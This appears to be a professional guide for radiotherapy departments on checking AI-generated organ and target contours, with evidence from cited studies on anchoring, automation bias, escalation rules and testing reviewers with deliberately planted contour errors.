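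- **Rectum, front wall.** The contour left out part of the wall in two of the four test patients with a lot of rectal gas. If there is gas beside the prostate, ask for a second look.

The College also suggests keeping a set of local cases in which the software went wrong, for new reviewers to practise on. Because errors vary by product, a radiographer who moves to another hospital needs that hospital's list, and each hospital needs to test again after a software update.

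Reviewers who are given a list of the tool's errors may assume that anything not on the list is safe. The department should tell them how many patients it tested the tool on and that a test of that size misses most rare failures.

### Whether every contour needs inspecting

Temple and Rowbottom draw a different conclusion from the rarity of gross failures. They argue that checks should ideally be concentrated where they are most needed, and that improving software may soon make it unnecessary for an expert to inspect every contour. They point out that people who rarely see errors are likely to miss them, and that adding more checks to compensate takes a lot of work when failures are few. They also note that the manual contours in their study had nearly as many gross faults as the software's, although nobody proposes a special inspection regime for manual contours.

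The premise about human reviewers is sound, but it doesn't follow that fewer inspections would be safer. A reviewer who caught only half of the 24 failures would have protected up to 12 patients. Checking a random sample would protect far fewer, since a department that inspects one contour in ten will see only about one failure in ten.

Targeted checks are more promising, because 22 of the 24 failures had an identifiable cause. But the researchers identified those causes after they knew which contours had failed. They didn't count how many patients with dental work or previous surgery had good contours, or test whether staff could have picked out the risky patients beforehand. Checks aimed at those causes would also have missed the other two failures. The study looked only for gross failures, as Temple and Rowbottom acknowledge, so its figures don't cover subtler errors such as a missing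 strip of rectal wall.

They accept that their proposal can't be used until there is a reliable way to sort contours without an expert. Until a department has one, it is better to use their findings to decide how closely to check each contour. A reviewer still looks at every contour, but the parotid of a patient with metal teeth gets more time and a more knowledgeable reviewer than that of a patient whose scan resembles those the department has tested.

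## Reviewing one patient's contours step by step

A reviewer can follow the same steps in the same order for every patient, although some contours deserve more time than others. The steps in the table mostly follow the advice of the Royal College of Radiologists. The evidence for them is largely indirect, because the studies usually measured how people draw contours or how contours affect dose, not whether a reviewer found an error.

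| Step | What the reviewer does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Confirms that the department has tested the software on this kind of patient, scan and structure | Known failures in unusual patients; expert opinion on the check itself |
| Window | Sets the range of greys on the screen to suit the organ | Studies of drawing, not of reviewing |
| Priority | Starts with targets and the organs beside the steep fall in dose | Dose studies; expert opinion on the order |
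| Search | Looks at every slice in three planes | Expert opinion |
| Protocol | Compares each border with the written definition | Studies of drawing, not of reviewing |
| Correction | Edits small errors and redraws large ones | Studies of time and accuracy; no tested threshold |
| Record | Notes what changed, why, and who decided | Expert opinion |

### Scope and window

The reviewer first checks that the patient and the scan fall within the scope of use, which takes about a minute. They should also look at the final contours on the planning CT, because if an oncologist drew the target on an MRI scan, any error in lining up the two scans will have shifted it.

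A CT scan contains far more shades of grey than a screen can show, so the viewer displays a chosen range, called the window. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to outlining structures on scans (Chupetlovska, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), shows one lung lesion outlined in two windows. The outlined volume was 4.7 cm³ in the soft-tissue window and 10.8 cm³ in the lung window. A reviewer using the wrong window could approve a contour less than half the right size, or spoil a good one. We can't tell from one lesion how often this happens, but choosing a preset window takes almost no effort. The College recommends the lung window for lungs and an abdominal one for bowel, where a reviewer might otherwise mistake gas inside the bowel for fat outside it.

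### Where to look first

The reviewer checks the targets first, then the organs close to them. In the cervical cancer study *BAT-RM*, doctors made 73% of their edits to the visible tumour or the CTV. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* reports that distance from the PTV helped identify head and neck organ contours that matched in shape but differed in dose.

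The pattern may not hold everywhere. According to an abstract on brain tumours published by Physician's Weekly, an error's effect on dose depended strongly on the error's direction relative to the target, but not on how close the organ was to the target. It therefore makes sense to start with the side of each nearby organ that faces the target.

Some organs are also much nearer their dose limits than others. Alzahrani, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation*, judged errors in brain organs against the gap between the dose and the limit. A 3% change in dose may matter for an organ at its limit but be harmless to one 30% below it. This gap is known only once there is a plan, so the planner should also send back the contour of any organ whose dose is close to its limit.

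### Whether to check everything equally

A more radical idea is to correct only the contours near the target. Magallon-Baro, Milder and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Using Unedited CT-Based DIR-Propagated Autocontours on Online ART*, tested leaving the organ contours entirely uncorrected. They used two programs to propagate the contours of the stomach, duodenum and bowel from the planning scan to 98 daily CT scans of 35 patients with pancreatic cancer. Plans based on an oncologist's contours met the organs' dose limits in 93% of the scans. Plans based on the uncorrected contours met them in 64% with one program and 56% with the other. The researchers concluded that in most sessions staff could skip manual correction or limit it to the region closest to the PTV.

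Their figures support partial correction better than no correction, since the uncorrected contours led to a broken dose limit in more than a third of the scans. The type of limit also favoured partial correction, because no more than 0.5 cm³ of each organ could receive 35 Gy, and tissue that receives that much nearly always lies beside the target. A limit on an organ's average dose, by contrast, depends on the whole contour. In the chest patients of Barati and colleagues, the software's errors affected average doses more than maximum doses.

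Clinicians also find it hard to judge by eye which errors matter. Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, asked four radiation oncologists and three physicists how 54 changes to brain tumour targets would affect the dose to nearby organs. The participants answered "worse" for 46% of the changes that made no difference, and none recognised the four that improved the dose. Such mistakes lead mainly to unnecessary editing, but they suggest that reviewers shouldn't rely on their own sense of the dose to decide what to skip.

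A sensible compromise is to look at every contour on every slice but vary the time spent on each. Within, say, 3 cm of the PTV, the reviewer examines the border itself. Further away, a quick look for gross errors is enough, except at the ends of organs with a limit on average dose or on the percentage irradiated.

### Looking at the bare scan first

The reviewer can hide the software's contours and draw a critical border on a few slices before revealing the software's version. The Iranian and Essen studies give good reason to think this would help, because doctors who edited the software's contours stayed close to them. But neither study tested this technique, and it is unlikely to remove the software's influence altogether. In the pathology experiment, participants who had already given their own estimates still moved towards the program's.

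Drawing the contour by hand makes disagreement with the software visible. A reviewer who has drawn the front wall of the rectum 6 mm further forward than the software has to choose between two lines and can't just approve the one on the screen. Dosimetrists in the Norwegian study took less than five minutes per organ to draw by hand, so three slices should take about a minute. This is worth doing for one or two borders beside the target. For the lungs, whose edges are obvious, starting from the software's contour is fine. A reviewer who can't draw the organ gains nothing from trying and should pass it to someone who can.

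### Searching the slices with the protocol open

Cross-sections usually show an organ's border best, while the side and front views reveal missing slices and abrupt ends. The College advises using all three planes on every slice. *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning*, a recent review, describes slice-by-slice approval as still necessary. The work is tedious. Ten organs averaging 60 slices each have 600 outlines, which take ten minutes to check in just one plane at one second each. A department that allows ten minutes per patient therefore doesn't leave enough time for a full check.

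The written protocol matters because the right border depends on the treatment. In the UK, staff contour the heart alone for conventional lymphoma treatment but include the pulmonary artery for stereotactic lung treatment, which delivers very high doses in a few sessions. Chupetlovska and colleagues cite studies in which a clear protocol made different people's contours more alike, and in which an atlas and training brought contours closer to those of experts.

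A protocol helps only if people follow it. In *The emerging role of radiation therapists in the contouring of organs* (Arculeo, Miglietta and colleagues, 2020), one radiation therapist and three oncologists in Milan contoured nine organs in ten patients with breast cancer. Their spinal cord contours overlapped fairly well, with a Dice of 0.80, but the centres were 1.2 cm apart on average. Some of the four hadn't carefully followed the written upper and lower limits.

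### Editing, redrawing and recording

The College advises editing a contour only if the change will affect the plan, and warns against edits that merely make it look hand-drawn. For organs, editing is usually better than redrawing. Søbstad and colleagues found it much faster than drawing and equally accurate. Redrawing is better when the software's line is wrong over a long stretch, because people who edit tend to correct too little. The reviewer should hide the old line before redrawing, or it will influence the new one.

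No tested threshold exists for when to switch from editing a contour to redrawing it. *BAT-RM* defines a major edit as a change to more than five adjacent slices or to more than 20% of the volume, and a department could use that definition as its threshold. A reviewer who can't tell where the border belongs should neither edit nor redraw.

The record should include the software version, the reviewer's name, the contours they changed, and any questions they asked a specialist, with the answers. The College suggests archiving the software's original contours and renaming the approved ones so that nobody mistakes an unchecked contour for a checked one. A site-specific checklist can hold most of this, and the College thinks it may also reduce automation bias.

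### What a reviewer can find without specialist anatomy

Some checks require care more than anatomical knowledge, and any trained reviewer can do them.

| Check | How to do it | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing slices | Scroll through the side and front views | A contour that ends early but neatly |
| Holes and stray fragments | Look for gaps inside the outline and islands outside it | A complete outline of the wrong tissue |
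| Swapped sides | Compare the labels with the scan's orientation marks | Any error on the correct side |
| Implausible volume | Compare with the department's usual range or with the paired organ | A contour of normal size in the wrong place |
| Overlapping organs | Look for contours that cross each other or enter the target | An error into tissue that nobody has contoured |

The volume check is the weakest. If an oesophagus contour should cover 80 slices and stops six slices early, it loses about 7% of its volume, which is well within the normal variation between people.

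Overlap is more revealing. *Clinical evaluation of the efficacy of limbus artificial intelligence software* describes 20 prostate plans that planners optimised using uncorrected software contours. In five, they had to give up some target coverage to protect the bowel. In four of those five, the software had labelled part of the seminal vesicles, inside the PTV, as bowel. A reviewer can notice bowel inside the target and ask about it without being able to recognise a seminal vesicle. Some overlaps are normal, such as the one between the PTV and the front wall of the rectum, so the protocol should list them.

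Correcting an error often takes more knowledge than finding it. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* reports brainstem contours that partly overlapped the spinal cord. The overlap is easy to see, but the reviewer must know where the brainstem ends to decide which contour to trim.

Other questions have no shortcut, such as where a lymph node CTV should end, or whether the soft tissue beside a tumour is oesophagus, lymph node or more tumour. The second may be unclear even to an oncologist. A neat contour doesn't help a non-specialist answer either question.

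### A chest case

Suppose a radiographer reviews the organ contours of a man whose lung cancer has spread to the mediastinum, the space between the lungs. She has completed a course like the one in Milan, where a therapist received 100 hours of contouring training. The therapist's contours had an average Dice of 0.83 with those of the junior oncologist who taught the course, slightly higher than the 0.80 between the junior and senior oncologists. But the study included only one therapist and no patients with complex anatomy. For the oesophagus, the average Dice among all four people was only 0.66. Arculeo and colleagues recommend that an oncologist review small and complex organs. The radiographer is therefore reasonably prepared to check the heart, but not an oesophagus that a tumour has displaced.

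The man is lying on his back, has no implants and has had no surgery, so he is within the scope of use. According to the department's error list, oesophagus contours may end early and may be wrong beside a tumour. The oncologist has already drawn the tumour and the CTV. The radiographer confirms that they have no gaps and are on the correct side, but she doesn't judge how far they should extend.

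She finds several errors. The left lung contour is missing two slices, which she sees in the front view and fills in. The heart contour starts three slices above the landmark in the protocol, so she trims it. In the side view, the oesophagus contour stops six slices short of the stomach. Below that point she can still follow the organ as a small ring with air inside, so she extends the contour to the junction the protocol specifies.

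The serious error is harder to see. The tumour has pushed the oesophagus 15 mm to the left over 14 slices, but the software has drawn an oval in the middle, where the oesophagus normally runs. The tissue inside the oval is tumour, which is almost the same grey as the oesophagus. The contour has a normal volume, no gaps and smooth edges in all three planes.

If she approves it, the planner will try to spare the oval and may reduce the dose to part of the tumour. The real oesophagus, 15 mm away, will have no dose limit.

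Her first clue is that the oval overlaps the oncologist's outline of the tumour. This doesn't prove an error, since tumours can invade the oesophagus, but somebody has to explain it. Her second clue comes from following the oesophagus down from the top of the chest, where it is easy to see. Just above the tumour, the oesophagus starts to drift left while the software's contour stays in the middle. A few slices lower, she can no longer tell which tissue is oesophagus.

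At that slice she must stop and call the oncologist. If she guesses, a wrong contour will still be wrong, but the record will show that a person corrected it, so the next reader will have more reason to trust it. The oncologist can look at the diagnostic scans, ask a radiologist if the scans are unclear, and redraw the 14 slices.

The clues could easily have been missing. There would have been no overlap if the oncologist hadn't drawn the tumour yet, or if the oval lay on a blood vessel that nobody had contoured. A radiographer in a hurry might also have missed the drift. So the rule should be to call a specialist whenever a tumour touches the oesophagus, whether or not she suspects a problem. She can usually see the contact on the scan or read about it in the report.

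Even with this rule, the procedure won't catch every error. If the software's border is off by 4 mm higher up the oesophagus, where little fat separates the organ from its neighbours, she will probably accept it, and the oncologist won't see the error if she asks only about the 14 slices. A specialist's answer may also be wrong. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, a review of 40 studies, attributes the software's poor results for the oesophagus to low contrast, variable shape and an indistinct edge, all of which make the organ hard for people to contour too.

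### When to escalate, and to whom

Radiotherapy departments already use escalation rules for another purpose. *Does the traffic light protocol capture dose deviations?* (Callens, Van Riet and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Leuven, Belgium, for handling changes in the chest during a course of treatment. Radiation therapists look at each day's scan and give it a colour. Green means treatment continues, orange means a physician reviews the session sooner than usual, and red means a physician must intervene before treatment goes on.

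The scheme is clear about who does what, but its colour codes only partly matched the dose. One of the researchers coded 604 sessions of 22 patients and gave 38% of them an orange code and none a red one. Orange codes for the tumour were associated with a small loss of target coverage, about 1.7 percentage points. Orange codes for the lungs, by far the most common, were not significantly associated with any dose measure. The researcher assigned the codes afterwards because the group's earlier work had found that, in practice, staff under-reported changes.

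Contour review could run into the same two problems. If more than a third of patients trigger a call, specialists will soon treat the calls as routine, and if the triggers depend on judgement, busy reviewers will leave some out. A few triggers based on facts anyone can verify are better. The table lists a suggested set, which each department would need to adapt.

| Trigger | Who responds | Deadline |
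|---|---|---|
| The patient or scan is outside the scope of use | Someone with demonstrated skill draws the structure by hand | Before planning |
| A tumour touches or displaces an organ, or the reviewer can't identify the organ on some slices | The oncologist for that cancer, with a radiologist if the images are unclear | Before planning |
| An organ overlaps the target in a way the protocol doesn't list | The oncologist | Before planning |
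| The structure is on the department's specialist-only list | The oncologist | Before planning |
| The reviewer has redrawn a contour, or made a major edit, near the PTV | A second reviewer with demonstrated skill | Before planning |
| An organ's dose is close to its limit, and only one person has approved the contour | A second reviewer, at the planner's request | Before plan approval |
| The software has put a contour in the wrong part of the body | The physicist in charge of the software, who warns other reviewers and the vendor | The same day |

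The brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves running from the neck to the arm, is an obvious candidate for the specialist-only list. In the survey *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, staff who contour organs reported more difficulty with it than with any other structure.

Peer review, in which colleagues discuss each other's contours, works alongside these rules. The College encourages departments to bring all approved auto-contours to peer review, for organs as well as targets, and to discuss cases where the software did badly. Peer review can't replace a call to the specialist, because the meeting may take place after planning has begun, when a correction means a new plan. A meeting also can't realistically go through every slice, so its time is best spent on the targets and on contours that somebody escalated or redrew, plus a few unremarkable cases to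 check that reviewers aren't missing things.

### Keeping the second reader independent

A second reader who sees the first reader's answer may simply agree with it. The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and another reader or a group settles disagreements. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't.

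Seeing a decision not to recall made no measurable difference, and cancer detection was similar whether or not the first decision was visible. Most centres either always showed the first decision or always hid it, so other differences between centres may explain part of the result.

On this evidence, knowing a colleague's verdict has a modest effect, and only when the colleague has raised an alarm. The main worry in contour review is false reassurance, for which Cooper and colleagues found no effect. But a second reviewer also sees a finished line on the border they are supposed to judge, and the Essen results suggest that such a line has a strong influence. Hiding the line is therefore probably more important than hiding who approved it.

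It is better for the first reviewer to send the scan without contours and ask, "Where is the oesophagus on slices 41 to 54?" than to ask, "Is this oesophagus all right?", which makes a yes more likely. The second reader marks the border on three of those slices before seeing either the software's contour or the first reviewer's. If the marks agree with the existing contour, the second reader can check the slices in between. Otherwise, the two reviewers discuss the difference, and a third person decides if they can't agree, as in breast screening. This would take a few minutes, which is practical for the small number of borders that need a second look.

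### When the patient is on the couch

For online adaptive radiotherapy, Shepherd and colleagues report sessions of 15 to 70 minutes, compared with 10 to 15 for conventional treatment. Slow checking is a problem because the contours go out of date as the organs move. The College says the same recommendations apply as for a first plan, but reviewers have to trade thoroughness against speed.

Staff can do part of the work beforehand. The department can define the scope of use, which must cover images from the treatment machine as well as planning scans. For each patient, the team can note which borders are hard to see, mark where the target ends, and name a specialist who will be available by phone.

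During the session, the reviewer checks the target first and then the parts of organs close to it. *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment* supports that order. Two oncologists judged that 98.6% of the structures the software had drawn from scratch needed little or no change, compared with 86.7% of the CTVs it had carried over from an earlier scan. Of the boost CTVs, which cover the smaller area that receives extra dose, 22.2% were unusable or needed major correction. The reviewer does not have time to draw practice slices for every organ, but can still look at the scan without contours for a few seconds before displaying the target contour.

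The team also has to decide what to do if time runs out. In the pancreatic study, going back to the original plan would have exceeded an organ's dose limit in 71% of the scans. New plans based on uncorrected contours spared the organs better than the original plan in 95% of scans with one program and 84% with the other. A new plan with corrections only near the target may therefore be the better option for such patients. However, the study didn't include errors in the target, and in a few scans the new plan was worse.

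If the reviewer can't identify a border beside the target, a specialist should look at it before treatment starts, on a shared screen if necessary. The protocol should set a time limit for this check and state whether staff use the original plan or postpone the session if time runs out. Doubts about organs further away can wait until after treatment, provided a colleague resolves them before the next session.

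## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A department can't tell from routine work what share of wrong contours its reviewers catch. It has a record when a radiographer calls the oncologist about a doubtful contour, but not when she approves a wrong one without noticing. To measure that share, the department can take contours that specialists have agreed are right, alter a few by a known amount, and mix them with unaltered ones for reviewers to check. It can then calculate the share of planted errors that reviewers found, and use the unaltered contours to measure how often they raise false alarms.

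### Why agreement and confidence are poor substitutes

Departments more often measure how closely the approved contour matches the software's, but the two can match almost perfectly whether the reviewer checked carefully or not at all.

Heavy editing doesn't mean a contour was checked well, either. In an abstract published by the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO, 2026), Simões and colleagues compared how five radiation therapists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute edited auto-contours of 195 head and neck patients. All five then judged a selection of the results without knowing who had edited them. One therapist had edited the left parotid much less than the others, and another had edited the oral cavity more. Both received low marks for those organs. On average, only 2.2 of their three contours were judged acceptable.

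Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of how well they correct contours. The junior doctors in the Bangladeshi experiment became much more confident when they used software, but their edits hardly improved its contours.

Planted errors also avoid relying on a reference contour that may itself be questionable. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 secondary school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI. Measured against the labels in a public database, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. But a panel of radiologists decided that 23 of the images didn't clearly belong in either category. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

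Specialists can reasonably disagree about where many contour borders lie. If they differ by 4 mm on the lower end of a prostate, a reviewer who doesn't correct a planted 3 mm shift there hasn't necessarily missed an error. The altered border therefore has to lie clearly outside the range that specialists would accept.

### Mystery shopping with OSAIRIS

The most relevant test of this kind is a "mystery shopping" exercise, named after the retail practice of sending in pretend customers. In *OSAIRIS*, Constantinou, Hoole, Wong and 29 co-authors (2025) evaluated an open-source program that contours organs at risk in the head and neck and the male pelvis. As part of turning it into a medical device, they tested whether clinicians would notice and correct errors in its output.

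The clinicians removed 72% of the head and neck errors and 81% of the prostate errors while editing. The researchers also found anchoring, which seemed stronger for some structures than for others.

These results can't be compared directly with those from Essen, although they look much better. In Essen, Guberina and colleagues measured the remaining distance at difficult borders and found that an average of 70% of the original error remained. The OSAIRIS percentages are based on counts of errors, which depend on how conspicuous the errors are and how much correction qualifies as removal. If a reviewer reduces a 10 mm error to 3 mm, one scoring rule might count it as removed and another as missed. A department therefore can't assume that its own reviewers would remove 72% of errors.

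The program saved an average of 5.4 minutes per prostate case and 30.3 minutes per head and neck case. More errors also remained after review in the head and neck cases, though haste may not be the reason, since the region contains many small organs with faint borders. A department could use part of those 30 minutes for a closer check and still save substantial time.

Constantinou's team also asked clinicians to rate contours without knowing who or what had drawn them. The clinicians rated the clinician-drawn reference contours no higher than the software's. This is an encouraging sign of the software's usual quality, but ratings of typical contours can't show whether the same clinicians would notice a rare bad one.

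### Ten missing slices

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston has planted errors in several tests of its Radiation Planning Assistant, which automatically draws contours and plans treatments. The center is developing the tool for clinics with few specialists, so it matters who can check the tool's work. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) tested three steps at which a person approves information before the tool makes a plan. Participants watched a training video and then, on a video call, worked through a set of patient cases. They believed they were evaluating how easy the tool was to use, and nobody told them to expect errors.

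| Reviewers | What they checked | Errors found | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 radiation therapists | Planning scans | 13 of 15 | 4.8 |
| 4 oncology residents | Treatment requests, original layout | 6 of 8 | 4.25 |
| 5 other oncology residents | Treatment requests, new layout | 10 of 10 | – |
| 3 physicists | Contours, after a restart | 0 of 3 | 4 |

For the contour test, the researchers altered the CTVs of two patients. In one, they deleted ten slices, which left visible gaps. In the other, they removed one side of the target on every slice. The first physicist reviewed ten patients and found one of the two errors. During that session, the team discovered that a software fault had kept the tool's report from showing warnings about large edits to a contour.

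The researchers repaired the fault and started again with only five patients because time was short. They dropped the one-sided target after hearing that physicists would leave its accuracy to the doctor. The missing slices were then the only planted error, and none of the three remaining physicists noticed them.

Three people are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Finding none of three errors is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 63%, by the formula used earlier for clean commissioning tests. But noticing an empty slice takes no specialist knowledge of anatomy, so a lack of that knowledge is unlikely to explain the misses.

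The physicists' comments suggest problems with how their task was set up. They had to find and upload a file, match the name of each structure, and read a long PDF of cross-sections that didn't include the side view, where a gap is easiest to see. They tended to see the approval as a way to move the plan along. Several said that contouring wasn't part of their job and that they felt uncomfortable questioning the tool or the doctor. Nealon and colleagues concluded that the step couldn't serve as a check of contours unless a dosimetrist or physician performed it. A department should therefore be wary of counting a later physics review as a second check of the contours.

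Participants who missed errors were about as confident as those who missed none. Among the ten participants whose individual ratings are available, the four who missed at least one error rated their confidence at an average of 4.75 out of 5, and the six who missed none averaged 4.5. The sample is tiny, and participants gave these ratings at the debriefing where they learned about the errors, so the ratings may not reflect how confident they felt while reviewing.

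One therapist rated their confidence at 5 and described all three errors aloud, but was distracted and approved every scan. A test should therefore score the reviewer's final decision as well as the errors they notice.

The residents' results illustrate a different remedy, which is a clearer treatment request. Two of the first four residents missed a wrong choice of lymph node regions on the request, which listed the regions for three targets in a dense block. The researchers then separated the left and right sides, and five new residents found every error. Chance alone would produce an improvement this large nearly one time in five, but a clearer layout is easy to make and sensible anyway.

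### Whether a checklist helps people who don't know the anatomy

A checklist can prompt a reviewer to look at a target, but the reviewer still has to know what the target should cover. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on this in *Development and validation of a checklist*. They planted the same five kinds of error in plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant: treatment of the wrong side, a misplaced reference point, a failure to identify the point where the beams meet, a wrongly scaled dose, and a target that didn't cover the intended region.

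Eight physicists with at least two years' clinical experience reviewed ten plans, five of which contained an error. Two weeks later, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist. Most of the physicists complained about the checklist's length, so the researchers cut it to 18 items. They then tested the short version on 14 senior medical physics residents, six of whom used it and eight of whom didn't.

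| | Physicists, no checklist | Physicists, 90 items | Residents, no checklist | Residents, 18 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Found the target-coverage error | 50% | 100% | 0% | 17% |

The last row suggests that the checklist helped mainly those who could already recognise the anatomy. This is plausible because the target included lymph node regions whose borders are hard to see, and a prompt to check coverage is little help to someone who can't recognise those regions. A wrongly scaled dose, by contrast, can be found by comparing figures, and the share of physicists who found that error rose from 25% to 75% with the checklist.

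However, 17% of six residents is one person. If two more had found the error, the residents' improvement would have been as large as the physicists'. Across all errors, the two groups improved by similar amounts, 20 percentage points for the physicists and about 17 for the residents. If the improvement was real, the checklist evidently helped less experienced people with some of the errors.

The comparison between the groups has other weaknesses. The physicists always used the checklist second, after practising on ten plans. The two groups also had different checklists. Some residents dropped out of the checklist group, perhaps because they were less committed. Residents also reported spending less time on each plan, and only 29% of them had gone through all the training material, compared with 60% of the physicists.

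The study therefore supports only the conclusion that physicists did better than residents when using a checklist. All eight physicists found the coverage error, but only one of six residents did, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Experience probably contributed, but the extra time and practice may have too. It is still unclear whether experience also makes a checklist more useful. By a rough calculation, a study to test this would need at least 30 people in each of four groups, with experienced and inexperienced reviewers randomly assigned to work with or without the same checklist.

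Until somebody runs such a trial, a department can reasonably use a checklist to make sure reviewers look everywhere. But it shouldn't let somebody approve a lymph node target they can't draw themselves just because they used the checklist.

### Finding every error by doubting everything

A reviewer who marks every contour as wrong will find all the planted errors. A test published in September 2026 came close to this. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues gave five MD Anderson physicists 20 automatically produced prostate plans. One plan had the wrong prescription, three had the wrong PTV margin, and one had both. The wrong margin was 3 mm in every direction, instead of the protocol's 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere.

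The protocol required at least 57 Gy to 98% of the prostate PTV. Plans made with the narrower margin appeared to meet this, but when the researchers calculated the dose to the correct PTV, the median was 56.2 Gy.

Four of the five physicists found the wrong prescription in the first ten plans, and three found the one in the second ten. The published headline figure of 80% therefore applies only to the first ten plans. Nobody questioned a correct prescription.

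Two physicists never commented on the margins, so they missed all four margin errors. The other three found all four but also objected to many of the 16 plans with correct margins.

| | Margin errors found | Correct margins questioned | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two physicists | 0 of 4 | None | – |
| Third physicist | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 13% |
| Fourth physicist | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 31% |
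| Fifth physicist | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 63% |

Specificity is the share of correct cases that a reviewer does not flag. If the test had not included the 16 correct plans, the third physicist would have appeared perfect. In practice, somebody would have had to investigate 18 plans to find four errors, and colleagues would soon have stopped taking the warnings seriously.

The margins were hard for the physicists to check. Two measured them by hand, which is difficult on a three-dimensional shape, and one recreated them in a different planning system, which expands contours slightly differently. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the affected structures didn't help, nor did adding a 5 mm reference outline. The physicists' experience ranged from three months to ten years, with no visible effect on who found the margin errors.

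Court and colleagues therefore prefer to prevent the error, for instance by having the tool fill in the hospital's standard margins and warn anyone who changes them. This is sensible when capable people perform badly at a check. The study was small, all its participants worked at one hospital, and a margin isn't an anatomical border. Its method still applies directly to contours, because a reviewer who edits good contours can waste time and make them worse.

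### Choosing the errors and the clean cases

A department that wants to test its own reviewers can take errors from its list of known software errors or from incident reports. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018) picked 17 errors that had scored highest for frequency and severity in a hospital's incident system and an international one. Eight physicists reviewed six mock patient charts containing these errors and found 67% of them overall. They caught a planned dose that differed from the prescription in 92% of reviews, but missed a plan made on the wrong CT scan in all six reviews. When detection rates vary this much between errors, the average depends heavily on which errors the organisers choose.

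Each error should come in several sizes. Another abstract from ESTRO (2026) describes this approach for radiation dose checks. Researchers tested three audit systems on 144 plans with planted errors of varying sizes, and defined clinically important errors as differences of 3%, 5% or 7% in the average target dose. The table below gives a possible set of contour errors for a prostate department.

| Planted error | Small | Medium | Large |
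|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum contour stops too low | 1 slice | 3 slices | 6 slices |
| Front wall of rectum left out | 3 mm | 6 mm | 10 mm |
| Bladder contour includes part of the prostate | 3 mm | 6 mm | 10 mm |
| Bladder contour has a gap | 1 slice | 3 slices | 6 slices |

The organisers should calculate how each error changes the dose. If a small error makes no difference to the plan, reviewers needn't correct it, and the department shouldn't count leaving it as a failure. The errors should also look like the software's own, because a jagged border drawn with a mouse would stand out among smooth ones. Organisers shouldn't judge difficulty by Dice, since Tozuka and colleagues describe a lung contour that scored well but failed when reviewers looked at it.

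Most contours in the test should be correct. Experiments often include far more errors than a clinic would see. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Such a high rate makes an effect easier to measure, but in a contouring test, reviewers would soon come to expect errors and might check more carefully than usual.

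A realistic error rate is possible because each patient has so many contours. With 30 structures per patient, planting ten errors among 1,000 contours would require about 33 patients. At 20 minutes per patient, each reviewer would need 11 hours, which is a lot even if spread over several months. Planting the same ten errors in 15 patients seems a reasonable compromise, because the errors would make up about 2% of the contours and the test would take five hours.

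### Keeping planted errors out of treatment

The test is safest when run on anonymised copies of past patients' scans, in a separate database from which nobody can send a plan to a treatment machine. The organisers should never alter the contours of a patient who is waiting for treatment. They also need to keep a list of every planted error and must remove the test cases afterwards, so that nobody uses a wrong contour for research or to train software.

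Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) avoided this by inserting made-up plans at random into a department's weekly peer review meetings. Their colleagues identified only 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. The researchers suggest inserting such plans routinely and shortening the meetings.

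A department that copies the idea for contours needs stronger safeguards, because the test case appears among real ones. The patient should be fictional, with no treatment appointment. A named person outside the review should watch the case and withdraw it as soon as the reviewer approves it, before planning starts. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when, and managers should agree beforehand to use the results to guide training and work assignments, not discipline.

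Participants shouldn't learn the answers until everyone has finished. In the September 2026 study, one physicist who had ignored margins started questioning them in a later round, after the issue had come up.

A good result on even a well-disguised test shows that reviewers can find errors, but they may not always do so day to day. In the poster *DETECTING AUTOMATION BIAS*, Doolan reports that three of four radiation therapists corrected auto-contours less in routine work than they had when the department first tested the software.

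### Scoring each structure and profession separately

For each planted error, the department should record whether the reviewer corrected it fully, corrected part of it, asked a specialist about it or approved it unchanged. Asking a specialist should count as finding the error, especially for a reviewer who isn't supposed to redraw that structure. The department should record partial corrections separately, with the remaining error in millimetres, because otherwise the results won't show anchoring, where reviewers stay too close to the AI's contour.

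A reviewer who misses an error may still know where the border belongs, so the organisers can then ask them to draw it on the same scan without the AI contour. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had correctly identified without the prompts.

Suppose ten dosimetrists and ten radiographers each review two planted errors, with these invented results:

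| Planted error | Dosimetrists who found it | Radiographers who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder contour has a gap | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rectum contour stops too low | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Overall, reviewers found 29 of 40 errors (73%), but that average hides where the radiographers had trouble. They found the gap as often as the dosimetrists did but mostly missed the error that required knowing where the rectum ends. They need training on that border, or a second look at it. General advice to be more careful would be the wrong response, since they were careful enough to find the gap.

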